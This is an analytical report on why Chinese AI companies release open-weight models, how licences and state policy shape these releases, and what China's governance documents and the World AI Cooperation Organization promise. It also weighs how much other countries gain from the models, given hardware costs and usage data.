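# China's promotion of open-source AI in international governance

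## Why Chinese companies publish their models and how the state supports it

Several of China's leading AI companies publish strong language models for anyone to download. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, made the practice famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. Alibaba does the same with its Qwen models, Moonshot AI with Kimi, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) with GLM, and MiniMax with a series of the same name. The Chinese government promoted open-source AI in a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 and has since made these releases part of its diplomacy. A year later, President Xi Jinping urged the world to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", as quoted in Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua discusses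 Moonshot's Kimi K3 and presents the new models as affordable help for less developed nations.

But the companies that make these models have to satisfy investors and customers. The extent to which poorer countries can rely on the offer depends on why the companies make it and how involved the state is.

### What a download contains

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values, which determine how the model responds to an input. In an open-weight release, the developer uploads the weights to a public site such as Hugging Face. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, keep their data there, and train the model further on their own material (fine-tuning). The developer cannot switch off a copy running on someone else's machine.

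*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) compared four Chinese model families and found that each came with weights, architecture and code. But developers rarely share their training data, so a user cannot rebuild the model or check what it learned from. Hardware also limits who can run the models. A model with about a billion parameters fits on a phone, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and Webster estimates that the most capable models can need millions of dollars in equipment to run at full capacity.

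With API access, the weights stay on a provider's servers and the customer sends requests over the internet, usually for a fee. The provider can change the price, replace the model or cut the customer off. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their leading models this way. Cloud companies other than the developer also host open-weight models and sell API access to them, which is how most users will use the largest ones.

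Open source strictly means that anyone may inspect, change and redistribute the software for any purpose. Many people think open-source AI must also include the training data and training code. Chinese officials and companies use the term more loosely, and for AI they usually mean open weights.

### Licences

A model's licence determines what people who download it may legally do with it. In December 2024 DeepSeek still limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model. A month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost anything. Many Chinese developers then adopted MIT or the similar Apache 2.0, according to the newsletter Interconnects AI. In 2026 Google and Meta moved to Apache 2.0, while the Chinese companies with the most advanced models tightened their terms.

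Moonshot has moved from asking for credit to seeking revenue. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, noticed that the company had stopped calling its licence "modified MIT". Under the terms in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, anyone may use, alter and sell the model, but a company that hosts models for others needs a separate agreement once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any twelve months. The newsletter Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform passes it. Using the model internally or building it into a specific feature of a product remains free. A health ministry can run K3 for its own staff without paying, but a national cloud company above that threshold has to negotiate with Moonshot before selling access.

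The other companies set different limits. *免费的代价* ("The price of free", 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, describes MiniMax's terms as stricter for small businesses than Moonshot's. Z.ai kept the wording of the MIT licence almost intact and added one condition for very large hosts, as noze's *GLM-5.3* explains. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 but placed licensing limits on its Max model, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. For another model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Alibaba's Qwen team asks every commercial host to obtain a separate licence.

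| Model | Licence | Main conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | MIT | Keep the copyright notice | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Qwen3 (April 2025) | Apache 2.0 | Standard terms, with patent rights | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Modified MIT | Display the model's name above 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | Willison |
| GLM-4.5 (July 2025) | MIT | Keep the copyright notice | Meinhardt and colleagues |
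| MiniMax M3 (June 2026) | Own licence | Agreement above $20 million a year from the product; smaller sellers display the name and notify MiniMax | TMTPost |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Own licence | Agreement for hosts above $20 million in group revenue; display rule as for K2 | Moonshot AI |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Near-MIT | Extra condition for hosts above $10 billion in group revenue | noze |
| Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) | Apache 2.0 | Standard terms | eWeek |
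| Qwen3.8-Max (August 2026) | Own licence | Separate licence for hosts and makers of AI work assistants above $50 million in group revenue | eWeek |

K3, M3 and Qwen3.8-Max are not open source by the strict definition, because a standard open-source licence cannot restrict commercial use. The companies and much of the press still call them open source.

### What the companies gain

Meinhardt and colleagues report that researchers at these laboratories themselves describe open release as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community. Z.ai went further in August 2026, when it put an unnamed model, "Ox Alpha", on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The model topped the daily usage chart before Z.ai identified it six days later as GLM-5.3-Flash. According to TMTPost, Z.ai withheld the name so that testers could not mark the model down for being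 Chinese. Rivals' releases also put pressure on companies to publish. Baidu published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, although its chief executive had been among China's loudest advocates of proprietary models.

Webster argues that the attention DeepSeek won showed other start-ups how open release could help them attract talent and investors. He gives no hiring figures, so his claim about talent is plausible but unproven. His claim about investors has some circumstantial support. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, Z.ai and MiniMax each published their most advanced open models at the end of 2025 and announced plans to go public soon afterwards. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion in late 2025 to $35 billion after a funding round in July 2026, the month it released K3. It is unclear how much open release contributed to these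 events, since investors may have been responding to the quality of the models.

Alibaba has a more direct route to money because it is China's largest cloud provider. A firm that builds on Qwen may well rent Alibaba's machines to run it. Singapore's national AI programme has decided to build on Qwen3, and Meinhardt and colleagues expect this to bring Alibaba cloud business from across Southeast Asia. Z.ai takes a similar approach but has no big cloud of its own. A permissive licence spreads its models cheaply, and some of the people who try them go on to pay for its developer platform and API, which brought in 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

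The last reason companies publish their models is a shortage of chips. Developers need chips both to train models and to run them for users, so a company without enough has to take chips from one use to supply the other. Once the weights are public, outside hosts can run the model for users on their own machines. More than ten outside services offered K3 within weeks of its release, and several had bought their own computing power to run it.

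### Did American chip controls cause the openness?

The scarcity results from US export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 with the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the 2022 rules. These facts alone do not show that the controls led Chinese firms to publish their models.

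*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looks for evidence of such an effect in the number of forks on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. A fork is a personal copy of a project that a developer makes to work on it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project for those linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. The gap was widest around the export controls that cut access to advanced chips. After 2022 Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models.

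This is suggestive, but it doesn't establish the claim. Forks show what developers use, not why companies publish. The study is also correlational, and Jin and colleagues write only that the pattern is "consistent with" a response to the controls. They note that both governments favoured open-source AI before the controls escalated. Companies also publish weights without facing a chip shortage. Meta did so with its Llama models, and many Chinese laboratories started out by building on Llama.

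The companies' behaviour gives the scarcity argument mixed support. Alibaba, which has the most capacity to serve users, kept its best models closed for longest, as the argument would predict. Z.ai fits it badly, because it has some of the most permissive terms yet wants users on its own servers. During the Ox Alpha test, it served more than 500,000 people free of charge on Chinese-made chips. The controls made efficiency urgent and outside hosting attractive, which probably strengthened firms' existing inclination to publish their models, but there is little sign that the controls created the practice.

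### Alibaba closes and reopens its best model

Alibaba had never published the weights of its top models, the "Max" line. From the first Max model in January 2025, it sold access through its API and released only smaller models, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026). It did the same with the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 in early 2026. Webster thinks Alibaba most likely did this for business reasons, since it has the machines to serve users and other services to sell them. The Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* reports that the company earned most of its AI-related cloud revenue by renting out processors and wanted customers to spend more on its proprietary models.

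Meanwhile Moonshot and Z.ai traded the lead among open models. Days after Moonshot launched K3 in July 2026, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in Shanghai, and it published the weights in August. According to Qwen's model card, this is the first open release of a Max-class model, but the downloadable version handles only text and always reasons step by step before it answers. Alibaba reserves image input, the option to turn reasoning off and built-in tools for customers of its hosted version.

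Alibaba also wanted large users to pay for its next open-source model. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model*, a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with a plan to ask large hosts for a share of their revenue, at a rate still under discussion. One of them said Moonshot was asking for up to 30%. By late August Moonshot was seeking that share from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and the talks had stalled over how to count a model's revenue when a cloud company sells it as part of a larger contract.

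Chinese models are widely used, but their developers earn far less than their American rivals. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Qwen reached that total over six months, and by mid-2026 Chinese models handled more than 60% of the traffic on OpenRouter. *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue Despite Growing* (China Money Network, 2026) gives estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group of annual recurring revenue, which is recent monthly revenue scaled up to a year: $65 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI, about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, $1 billion for Moonshot, $800 million for MiniMax and $500 million for DeepSeek. The two American companies therefore earn about ten times as much as the six Chinese ones together. These figures cover customers at home and abroad.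 Overseas shares are harder to find, though TMTPost puts MiniMax's at around 60%. When another company runs a developer's model, that company collects the fee, and the new licences are an attempt to recover part of it.

### What the state provides

The Chinese government supported open source before any of these models existed. The New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 promoted it as a way to pool the strengths of universities, companies and ministries, and Webster traces Xi's phrase "open source and openness" to that document. Its drafters were thinking of software and shared research. The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, made open source part of national digital strategy and encouraged developer communities and the sharing of code, hardware designs and datasets. Jin and colleagues consider this more than symbolic because five-year plans shape public investment and the work of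 local governments.

The most detailed statement is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025), known as the "AI Plus" opinions. In it, China's cabinet promises to support open-source communities and set up incentives for contributors. It also encourages universities to count open-source work towards course credit for students and recognition for academic staff. A separate item on financial support, long-term capital and government procurement covers AI in general and does not require anyone to publish anything. The State Council sets targets for the spread of AI devices and agents, 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but sets no target, budget or deadline for open source. It does not oblige any company to release a model.

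Support is firmer at other levels. The OpenAtom Foundation, which Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and others founded in 2020 with backing from the industry ministry, incubates open-source projects and helps write national standards. The research firm China Policy says that taking a project through the foundation can lead to sales to state-owned enterprises. Public bodies are already customers, with at least 72 local government agencies using DeepSeek models by March 2025. City and district governments also pay cash rewards. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward for registering an AI model from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and several local governments hand out vouchers for computing time. But these rewards go to registered models, whether open or closed. Meinhardt and colleagues find that some local governments have programmes specifically for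 open-source work, and they describe the state's main contribution as a favourable environment, including decades of investment in engineering education.

### State strategy or company choice?

Some scholars see this as a deliberate strategy. Yang, of Dalian University of Technology, argues that Beijing has repurposed openness to serve technological self-reliance, control over applications and data, and competition with the United States in the name of "AI democratization". The long documentary record supports him, as do articles in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading journal, one of which praised open source in May 2026 as a way to "concentrate collective force".

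Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, which the newsletter ChinaTalk first published, instead finds that private companies dominated throughout, in both developing and deploying models. Companies in China must register generative AI services for the public before launch, and Qian analysed more than 6,000 of these filings, up to November 2025. State bodies mostly built specialised tools. China Mobile had three models in the register and China Telecom had five. The government influence Qian found came from local governments competing through subsidies, and five provinces accounted for over 80% of the activity.

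Qian notes that the register lists model families but rarely their updates, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and that it omits military, internal and overseas work. Subsidies also inflate the count. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* found 66 registrations by Alibaba and three by DeepSeek, figures that do not reflect the companies' relative importance. More importantly for this dispute, a filing shows who built a service but not whether, or why, the builder published the weights. Private ownership does not prove independence from the state either, since Z.ai has state entities among its investors. Qian's data are stronger evidence against a centrally run model industry than against official influence on openness.

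Companies appear to have decided for themselves whether and when to release their models. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before V3 attracted attention, and Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a government symposium only after that. Alibaba withheld its best model while official praise for openness was at its height, apparently without penalty, and published the next one when competitors were gaining on it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to hold back the GLM-5.3 weights for about two weeks because of cybersecurity risk.

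The second reading therefore fits the releases better, except that Beijing had already favoured open source for years before 2025 and had mentioned open-source AI in its diplomacy as early as October 2023. DeepSeek and its successors gave it something worth offering. Webster has no doubt that the state could stop a company from releasing weights, by law or by other means, and the export rules that China proposed in October 2026 would formalise part of that power. There is good evidence that the state can forbid publication, but no comparable evidence that officials have ordered a company to publish. If companies lost interest in releasing their models, the state would need the power to make them publish in order to keep a diplomatic promise of open models.

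## What China's governance documents say about open source

Chinese officials have issued a series of international AI documents since 2023, and none requires a company to publish a model. Most are declarations of aims. The exception is the treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in which governments agree only to encourage open source.

The central text is the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The World AI Conference, which China hosts in Shanghai every year, published the 13-point plan on 26 July 2025. It calls on "all parties" to act, but no government signed it and it creates no legal duties.

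### Point 5 of the 2025 Action Plan

Point 5, "Creating a diverse, open, and innovative ecosystem", is about open source. Each of its four sentences begins "We need to", and "we" is never defined.

The drafters propose "cross-border open-source communities" and "secure, reliable open-source platforms". The communities would be groups of developers in different countries who maintain shared software, and the platforms would be the sites where they store it. The best-known sites, GitHub and Hugging Face, are American, so "reliable" may mean safe from US sanctions, though it could just as well mean free of malicious code. The same sentence recommends open sharing of "basic resources" to make it cheaper to start using AI and to avoid duplicated investment. Those resources might include model weights, datasets or programming tools.

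The next sentence covers an open-source compliance system, which would presumably help people follow licences and other laws, and technical safety guidelines for the communities themselves. The drafters also want developers to share resources, and their only examples are "technical documentation and API documentation". OpenAI and Anthropic publish API documentation for models whose weights they keep secret, so a company with no open models could comply with this clause.

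Point 5 ends by mentioning compatibility between "upstream and downstream products" and the "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". A model is upstream of the applications built on it, and a chip is upstream of the model, so compatibility could mean making models run on many kinds of chips, including Chinese ones. The word "non-sensitive" matters more because the plan doesn't define it or specify who decides what it covers. A government could classify its best models as sensitive and withhold them without contradicting the plan. The export rules China proposed in October 2026 begin to settle what the word means for Chinese companies.

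The plan does not mention weights, in point 5 or elsewhere. It sets no budget or deadline for open source, and no procedure for checking whether anyone has acted.

Several other points affect what openness could achieve. Point 4 covers the electricity, networks and data centres without which a downloaded model is of little use, and promises to help the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". Point 12, on capacity building, encourages leading AI countries to set up joint laboratories, training programmes and shared datasets, but does not list model sharing. It also lists events that match suppliers with buyers, so the proposed help includes sales. Point 11 makes the UN the "main channel" for this work and supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a regular governance dialogue.

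### AI as a public good

The plan opens by calling AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". Economists use "public good" for something, such as street lighting, that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can easily stop people from using. Weights under a permissive licence come close, since copying them costs almost nothing and the developer cannot recall them. A model sold through an API does not qualify, and neither do the chips and electricity needed to run one. The term therefore fits permissively licensed weights much better than AI as a whole, and it fits weights less well when companies add licence conditions like those for Kimi K3.

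China's official argument is roughly that AI should benefit everyone but many countries cannot afford to develop it, and that openness lowers the cost, so a country that shares its technology serves the common interest. Premier Li Qiang made most of this argument at the 2025 conference. The Tribune reports that he asked for AI to be treated as an international public good and said China would be more open in sharing its open-source technology.

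A year later, Xi (2026) used "public goods" in a looser, diplomatic sense in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. He said China was committed to providing them and gave as examples a UN resolution, an action plan, a cooperation initiative and WAICO, none of which is an AI model. He mentioned open source once, in a passage on innovation and growth, where he spoke of a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage it. Liu (2026) connects open source to public goods more directly in *How China's 'AI+' initiative is powering shared global growth*, an article for the state newspaper People's Daily. The article calls China's cooperation initiative a public good and presents the country's open-source models as the technical foundation for that initiative.

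### Restrictions as an abuse of national security

The other official argument is aimed at countries that withhold technology. The 2025 plan mentions only the need to "reduce and remove technology barriers", in point 2, and names no country. Xi was blunter in 2026, urging countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to reject putting one country's security above that of others. He didn't name the United States either, but its controls on AI chips were the obvious target.

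The reasoning is that governments may protect their security, but AI also serves hospitals, farms and schools. On this reasoning, a government that restricts AI too broadly denies other countries those benefits to preserve its own lead. Xi did not state this explicitly, but in a separate passage on help for the Global South he called for preventing "new historical injustice in AI".

Recent events had given the argument some force. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models, then reversed the order within weeks. *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites a Politico report that American executives feared the order would hurt Washington's own programme to promote AI exports. A ministry running downloaded weights on its own machines would have kept its access. But open weights do not get around the chip controls,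 because a country without enough chips cannot run the largest models even if it can download them.

Xi and the plan also offer no test for telling a legitimate restriction from an overstretched one. The plan limits the open flow to "non-sensitive" technology, which allows governments to hold some back. Xi asks for AI to be "secure and controllable" shortly before his remark about overstretching. The disagreement with Washington is therefore about which restrictions are legitimate and who should decide.

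Google and Meta also publish open-weight models, so the contrast between Chinese and American approaches is less sharp than some accounts suggest. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, for example, describes two paths for AI governance, an open-source and inclusive one led by China and an American one built on export controls.

### From the 2023 initiative to the 2026 Cooperation Plan

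The documents have similar names and overlapping contents.

| Date | Document | Issued by | Place of open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi Jinping | A mention |
| September 2024 | AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All | Chinese government | Not one of the main areas |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Shanghai conference | Point 5 |
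| July 2025 | International Open Source AI Cooperation Initiative | Launched at the same conference | The whole subject |
| September 2025 | AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative | Chinese government, at the UN | Not one of the five headings |
| July 2026 | Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development | China's planning agency and other departments | Item 3 of eight |

The 2023 initiative set out general principles. The text that China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission begins by giving development and security equal weight and proposing an open, fair governance system. In 2024 China shifted its emphasis to practical help. It sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on capacity building, which passed unanimously with more than 140 co-sponsors, according to Liu. It then published its own plan, whose main areas Global Times (2025), a state newspaper, lists as infrastructure,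 industry, training, data and security.

Open source became prominent in China's governance documents only in July 2025, six months after DeepSeek released R1. The Shanghai conference launched an open-source initiative alongside the Action Plan. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) describes the initiative as supporting joint development and shared governance while respecting intellectual property. In September, the AI Plus initiative extended a domestic programme abroad. The initiative's five headings are public well-being, technology, industry, culture and talent.

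The planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, published the 2026 Cooperation Plan on 17 July 2026, the day of Xi's speech. According to Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026), it is meant to advance Xi's idea of AI as an international public good. The open-source item in the Chinese text has three sentences, which in close paraphrase propose to:

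- encourage countries to build international open-source AI communities together, develop exchanges between such communities, and promote the sharing of general-purpose large models, basic algorithms and software components;
- draw up an open-source compliance system and safety rules jointly;
- support countries in innovating locally on the basis of open-source models, and build a global open-source ecosystem that is open, safe, orderly and jointly governed.

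This goes further than point 5 because the drafters now name general-purpose large models, the kind that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish, as something to share, and endorse other countries' efforts to adapt them. Readers who rely on official English summaries can easily miss the change. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), for instance, mentions the communities and the ecosystem but not the models.

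The plan is a policy document of Chinese government departments, so other countries are not parties to it, and it places no duty on companies. It doesn't specify who should share which models, or on what licence terms. It also promises affordable computing services for developing countries, which would help them run the models, but gives no amount. The only date in the plan is 2030, which appears in the name of the UN's development goals.

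### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed WAICO at the 2025 conference, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Serbia. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) counted 38 founding members.

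Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who went through the agreement article by article, finds that it mentions open source in Article 3, which lists the organisation's functions. One function is to strengthen scientific cooperation and "encourage joint efforts to develop an open-source ecosystem". Others include matching supply with demand among members, capacity building, and coordinating AI strategies, rules and technical standards. The organisation may deal only with civilian AI. None of the listed functions would let it require a member state to release a model or a company to keep one open.

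A council of all member states makes the decisions, supported by a secretariat. Two-thirds of members must be present, and the council aims for consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision among 29 members, but if the minimum of 20 members attended and all voted, it would take 14. He thinks the council might one day adopt binding principles or guidelines, though it has not yet done so. Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency. With the council's approval, the organisation may also take money from companies and individuals, so a firm such as Alibaba could help fund it.

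The treaty takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement* (2026), and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) confirms that China was the first country to ratify it. Magliveras points out that an organisation with only three members would hardly be more than a bilateral arrangement.

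WAICO is somewhat at odds with the 2025 plan's promise to make the UN the main channel, because it is a separate body with headquarters in Shanghai. Its agreement does provide for "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework", though, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he calls WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

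### Pledges that can be checked

In his 2026 speech Xi made three promises for the next five years, so others can check them by mid-2031:

- 5,000 places for developing countries in AI training programmes and seminars;
- AI application cooperation centres with six groupings of countries: the African Union, the Arab League, ASEAN in Southeast Asia, CELAC in Latin America and the Caribbean, the BRICS group of emerging economies, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian security and economic bloc;
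- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese early-warning system for dangerous weather.

The training pledge comes to 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight per country if divided evenly among the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN. The value of a place also depends on the length of the seminar, which could be an afternoon or several months. The promise of centres is even vaguer, because Xi specified no budget, staff or computing capacity for them. None of the three pledges concerns the release of models.

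### Agenda-setting without obligations?

Critics say that China is shaping the international agenda without taking on any duties. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Slovak think tank, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now. But he argues that an organisation that trains officials and coordinates standards can change what governments regard as normal, and that members may then promote China's preference for state control of information in more influential bodies. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS sees the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread through the use of Chinese models and infrastructure,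 in which case the vagueness of the documents does Beijing little harm.

In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China similarly describes open source as a chance to make the world depend on Chinese technology. She also notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organisations had little success, and says she will believe in WAICO when a broader range of countries joins. The eight countries that signed in late July did not broaden it much, since none was a Western democracy.

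China's defenders can reply that most international AI declarations are also non-binding, and Magliveras's survey of the field largely supports this. The UN's resolutions and its new dialogue cannot produce binding law on AI, and the OECD's principles are a recommendation. The Council of Europe concluded a binding convention in 2024, but no state had ratified it when Magliveras wrote. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it is the law of one bloc. None of these instruments requires companies to publish their models either.

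This answers the complaint about legal force but not the one about content. A non-binding pledge can still be specific, like Xi's promise of training places. Beijing could have promised to fund the hosting of open models in a certain number of countries, or to exempt models already released from new export restrictions for a fixed period. It made no such promise, so if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, no other government could cite a commitment that China had broken.

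## What other countries gain, and whether they become dependent

Beijing has not promised that Chinese models will stay open, but other countries can keep using the weights that companies have already published. How much they gain depends on what they can do with those weights, which may take up hundreds of gigabytes.

### What a download provides

A health ministry in Jakarta can run a Chinese model on its own machines without further permission, as long as it follows the licence, and it can keep patient records in the country. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) connects such models to national sovereignty because public institutions can fine-tune them on local data under their own laws. A university can keep an exact copy of a model and repeat an experiment years later, when a company that sells API access may have retired that version.

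The ministry can also improve the model in its own language. Its staff would collect text, turn some of it into sample questions and answers, train the model further, and have native speakers test the result. This takes far less computing power than training a new model, but the ministry would still need chips, electricity and engineers. It would also need text in the local language, which may be the hardest to find if the language has few books or websites. The training places that Xi promised might help with the shortage of engineers.

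Some projects have managed to adapt Chinese open models to local languages. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, adapted Alibaba's Qwen3 into two models called Sunflower, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, to cover Uganda's many languages. AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, further trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Southeast Asian languages. Both started from mid-sized models, and neither had to pay for the original training. It is much less clear how many people use the resulting models.

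### What it costs to run one

Memory is the first obstacle to running a large model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has one trillion parameters, which take up about 500 GB at 4 bits each. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory, so storing the parameters alone takes at least seven chips. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, so a server with eight chips is a more realistic minimum. K2.5 uses only 32 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), but this reduces computation, not memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

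The table applies the same arithmetic to other models. It assumes $25,000 per chip, towards the low end of what buyers paid for an H100 in its first years on sale.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | 80 GB chips needed | Cost of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | None; a laptop will do | None |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1, or a good gaming card | Up to $25,000 |
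| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 | $175,000 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB | 15 | $375,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 | $450,000 |

These sums leave out the rest of the server, cooling, spare parts and salaries. An eight-chip server can also draw around 10 kilowatts at full load, which is a problem where the power supply is unreliable.

For a modest user, API access is much cheaper than buying hardware. K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens in January 2026, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. At that price, a ministry whose 1,000 staff each used 20,000 tokens a day would pay $24 a day, or about $6,000 over 250 working days. Eight chips at $25,000 each would cost $200,000, enough to pay for about 33 years of that service. With fifty times the use, the annual bill would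 reach $300,000 and buying hardware might make sense, although one server might not be enough.

For most ministries, the reason to run a large model themselves is control over data and access. Those that choose an API still benefit from open weights, because several companies can host the same model and compete on price. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score as K2.5 on a combined index of AI tests but cost four times as much. The gap looks far larger when a premium model is compared with a budget one. Sinolytics, a consultancy, finds that Claude Opus 4.8 costs 89 times as much per output token as DeepSeek V4 Flash.

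Small models are more practical than large ones for poor institutions. According to Hugging Face, models with a few hundred million parameters already handle search, tagging and document processing, and models with a few billion are widely used for coding and reasoning. A district hospital could sort referral letters on a computer it already owns, without needing K3 or a data centre.

### How much other countries use the models

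In July 2026, an official of China's industry ministry said Chinese open-source models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide (Global Times, *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion*, 2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) had given the same figure in April. Neither report explains which platforms or models the total covers.

Lambert and Brand (2026) explain their method in *The ATOM Report* and find a much smaller number than the official total. They tracked about 1,500 prominent language models on Hugging Face and counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones. The official total may include many more models and other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports about 2 billion Qwen downloads on Hugging Face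 in 2026, but more than 3 billion across all platforms since Qwen's launch.

Even a careful download count is a poor measure of how much a model is used. Hugging Face records a download whenever a computer requests a model file, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year. A cloud company may download a model once and use it to serve a million people. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the kind typically used in automated tests. Lambert and Brand still argue that the Chinese lead is real, because other measures show the same trend.

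One of those measures is derivatives, the modified versions that people upload. They are better evidence of interest because making one takes some work. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen in August 2026, while Alibaba claims more than 300,000, as Rai reports. At least some of the gap comes from differences in what counts as a Qwen derivative. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 for the Qwen family but more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen. Many derivatives are compressed copies. Lambert and Brand exclude the common types of compressed copy and still find that Chinese models were the base for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026. Qwen alone accounted for 69%, so the lead comes almost entirely from one company.

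*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13% of weekly traffic in the year to November 2025, and nearly 30% in some weeks. By July 2026 they held the top five places, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

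State media have made too much of these rankings. In February 2026 CGTN (2026) presented them as "global token usage", but OpenRouter has no data on people who buy directly from OpenAI or run a model on their own machines. Free offers can also inflate the totals. Sinolytics attributes a jump of about 150% in one week's traffic to free access to two models, one Chinese and one American. Token counts are also a poor guide to value. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of customers' spending on the platform.

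Africa accounted for 0.46% of OpenRouter's tokens and South America for 1.21%, judging by customers' billing addresses. The OpenRouter rankings therefore provide almost no evidence about whether Chinese models help poorer countries in Africa. The low share doesn't prove that Africans rarely use these models, because a university running Qwen on its own server would not appear in the data.

Scientific papers give a better idea of who the users are. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models*, searched 21 million articles with software trained to tell whether researchers had used a language model or only mentioned one. The search found 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin focused on papers that used a single family of models, because papers that compare many models tend to include all the popular ones. In 2026, 44% of the single-family papers used an open-weight family,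 and about 60% of those used Chinese models.

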